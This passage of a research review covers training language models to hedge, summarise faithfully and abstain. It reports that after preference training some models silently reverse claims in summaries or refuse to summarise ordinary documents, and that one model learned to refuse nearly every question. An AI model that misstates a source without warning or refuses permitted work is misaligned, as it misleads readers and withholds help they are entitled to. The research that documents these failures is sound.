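Researchers asked a model each question ten times and measured what share of its other answers were compatible with a given one. They added "possible" to the answer if the share was 50 percent, "likely" if it was 60 percent, and "certain" if it was more than 90 percent. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with these words added, without telling it which answers were right.

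A score of 0.5 means the hedges had no relationship to the model's consistency, and 1 means they matched it perfectly. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

Some of the resulting answers are honest but odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. "I don't know" would be more useful to someone who wants to know the director.

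This method has a more serious problem with summaries of documents, because it measures how much a model's answers agree with one another, not how certain the source's claims are. Suppose a paper says that a drug may cause headaches, and all ten of a model's summaries say that it does cause them. The method would mark the claim as certain because the summaries agree, and the training would reinforce the mistake. A model that struggled with a long court judgment might give conflicting readings of a firm ruling, and would then learn to hedge it.

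*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) distinguishes "I am uncertain", which expresses a model's own doubt, from "It is uncertain", which expresses uncertainty in the data. In a summary of the Harbour judgment, "I may have misread sentence 6" and "the court left this open" would give a customer very different information. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions with no source document, so their results don't show whether a tuned model would make this distinction.

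### Do confidence words keep their meaning?

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged a model's confidence across the sentences containing it, again measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers.

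These averages predicted a model's confidence on new questions from the same set fairly well, with errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so its "likely" can mean quite different levels of confidence in different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 8 to 12 points.

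Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from sentences without any hedge, which Liu and Cohan had included in the ranking. When they removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It therefore seems that a reader can learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it chooses "possibly" or "probably".

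In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave each of nine models a simulated set of predictions, for example about a flood, and asked it to describe both the likelihood of the event and the uncertainty of the prediction. The models usually chose the same phrase for identical inputs. This doesn't contradict Liu and Cohan, who compared the same words across different tasks. However, the order of the phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers, and the models did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood.

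Giving the models the exact summary figures didn't solve the problem, so they apparently have trouble putting even a known quantity into words. That is discouraging for summaries, where the model only has to report the source's level of certainty. Most of the nine models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

### Teaching summarisers to stay faithful

Developers can also train a model on pairs of summaries, one more faithful than the other. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the model to make the better summary in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

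People who rate summaries often overlook factual errors, so their preferences are a poor guide for training a model to summarise accurately. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses two automatic checkers instead. One compares the meaning of a summary's sentences with the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The model being trained writes two similar summaries of each text, and the pair goes into the training data only if both checkers score the same one higher.

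Ye and colleagues trained four models on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They compared their method with others, including training on reference summaries, training on general human preferences, and a simpler rule that always prefers the summary from one method of generating text. They report consistent gains in factual accuracy, with small, older models catching up with larger ones.

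This approach can teach a model only the distinctions that affect the checkers' scores. A checker that tests only for matching content, like the lenient one described earlier, may give almost the same score to "the court assumed the limit was fair" and "the court ruled that the limit was fair". A trivial difference elsewhere in the summaries could then determine which one the model is trained to favor.

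*TrueBrief* (2026) likewise reports that results depend heavily on the quality of the bad examples. Small models became most faithful when the bad summaries included both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions, but training was less effective when the summaries contained many more errors. If the same holds for teaching models to tell what a source decided from what it left open, developers would need bad summaries whose only error is something like writing "ruled" where the source says "assumed".

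### When preference training changes what a source says

Preference training can also make summaries less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which the models would accept in one and reject in the other. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and measured how much less often the models faithfully reported the rejected claims than the accepted ones.

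Some developers publish versions of a model from successive stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when this gap appeared. The table gives the gap in percentage points after training on example answers and after DPO.

| Model | After example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The type of error also changed. When the documents made false claims on safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 91 to 36 percent after DPO. The share that reversed the claim without warning, leaving a reader to believe the study had found the opposite of what it reported, rose from 6 to 47 percent.

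Other models failed in more visible ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap, 32 points, but it often refused to write the summary and rarely reversed a claim. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models worse, such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose gap grew from 26 to 41 points.

Some of the changes that Zahraei and colleagues count as errors are less harmful than others. For example, changing "confirmed" to "claims" makes the study's conclusion sound less certain but still tells the reader whose conclusion it is. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary followed by a separate warning that the claim is false, which is probably the best response to dangerous medical advice.

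Zahraei and colleagues suggest that DPO teaches models to avoid repeating harmful claims, and that models then extend this habit to other subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of about 20 points appeared in a training run without the safety data.

The effect seems to require a confident belief. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, every model reported at least 87 percent of the rejected claims faithfully when asked directly. A model would therefore probably report a ruling about emails to a storage company faithfully, but its summary might distort a witness's false medical claim or a court's outdated account of a disease. Zahraei and colleagues used invented study reports, so nobody knows how often this happens with court judgments.

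### Training models to abstain

A model should say so when its search finds no answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require combining several facts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value in between for refusing to answer.

The reward for refusing was hard to set. A model trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 refused 99.9 percent of the questions and answered none correctly, even though that reward should discourage only answers with less than a 5 percent chance of being right. Refusing is much easier than a search with several steps, so the model probably learned to refuse before it had learned to search well.

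Zhang and colleagues set a separate reward for refusing to answer each question. The reward was higher if an earlier version of the model usually got the question wrong, and it fell for all questions when the model refused too often. Before this training, they used 5,000 worked examples to teach the model to search.

At the best setting, refusals rose from 1 to 19 percent. Correct answers fell from 55.2 to 52.9 percent of all questions, but rose from 55.9 to 66.2 percent of the answers given. Per 1,000 questions, that is roughly 160 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. This setting still encourages fairly risky answers, since answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 25 percent, leaving aside the adjustment for excess refusals.

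Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable results. When these made up 30 percent of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52 percent of the test questions, while the model already trained on worked examples refused 2 percent.

A model trained to abstain may also stop doing so when the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told a model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on those questions dropped to zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on example refusals transfers poorly to other subjects.

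*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a small model to decline first and then identify the missing information or ask a clarifying question. This kind of reply would suit the Harbour customer better than a bare "I don't know", because it could tell her what the judgment left out.

### Reserved questions, party claims and dicta

None of these experiments trained or tested a model on reserved questions or dicta. Damani, He, Eikema and Zhang and their colleagues all used factual or mathematical questions with known answers, though the model sometimes lacked the evidence to find them. Zahraei and colleagues come closest to testing a claim's status, because they check whether "confirmed" stays "confirmed", but their documents contain no opposing parties and no court to decide between them. The sentence labellers described earlier did learn to mark litigants' arguments, in judgments from Hong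 Kong and India.

Rewards designed for unanswerable questions could discourage good answers to questions that a source left open. For example, "The court left text messages for another case" is a complete and correct answer, so it should earn the full point. If a grader counts it as an abstention, it would receive zero points under the penalty scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose and only a partial reward under the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use.

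A confidence threshold doesn't separate what a source decided from what it left open, because a model can predict with 90 percent confidence how a court will rule on a question that no court has yet decided.
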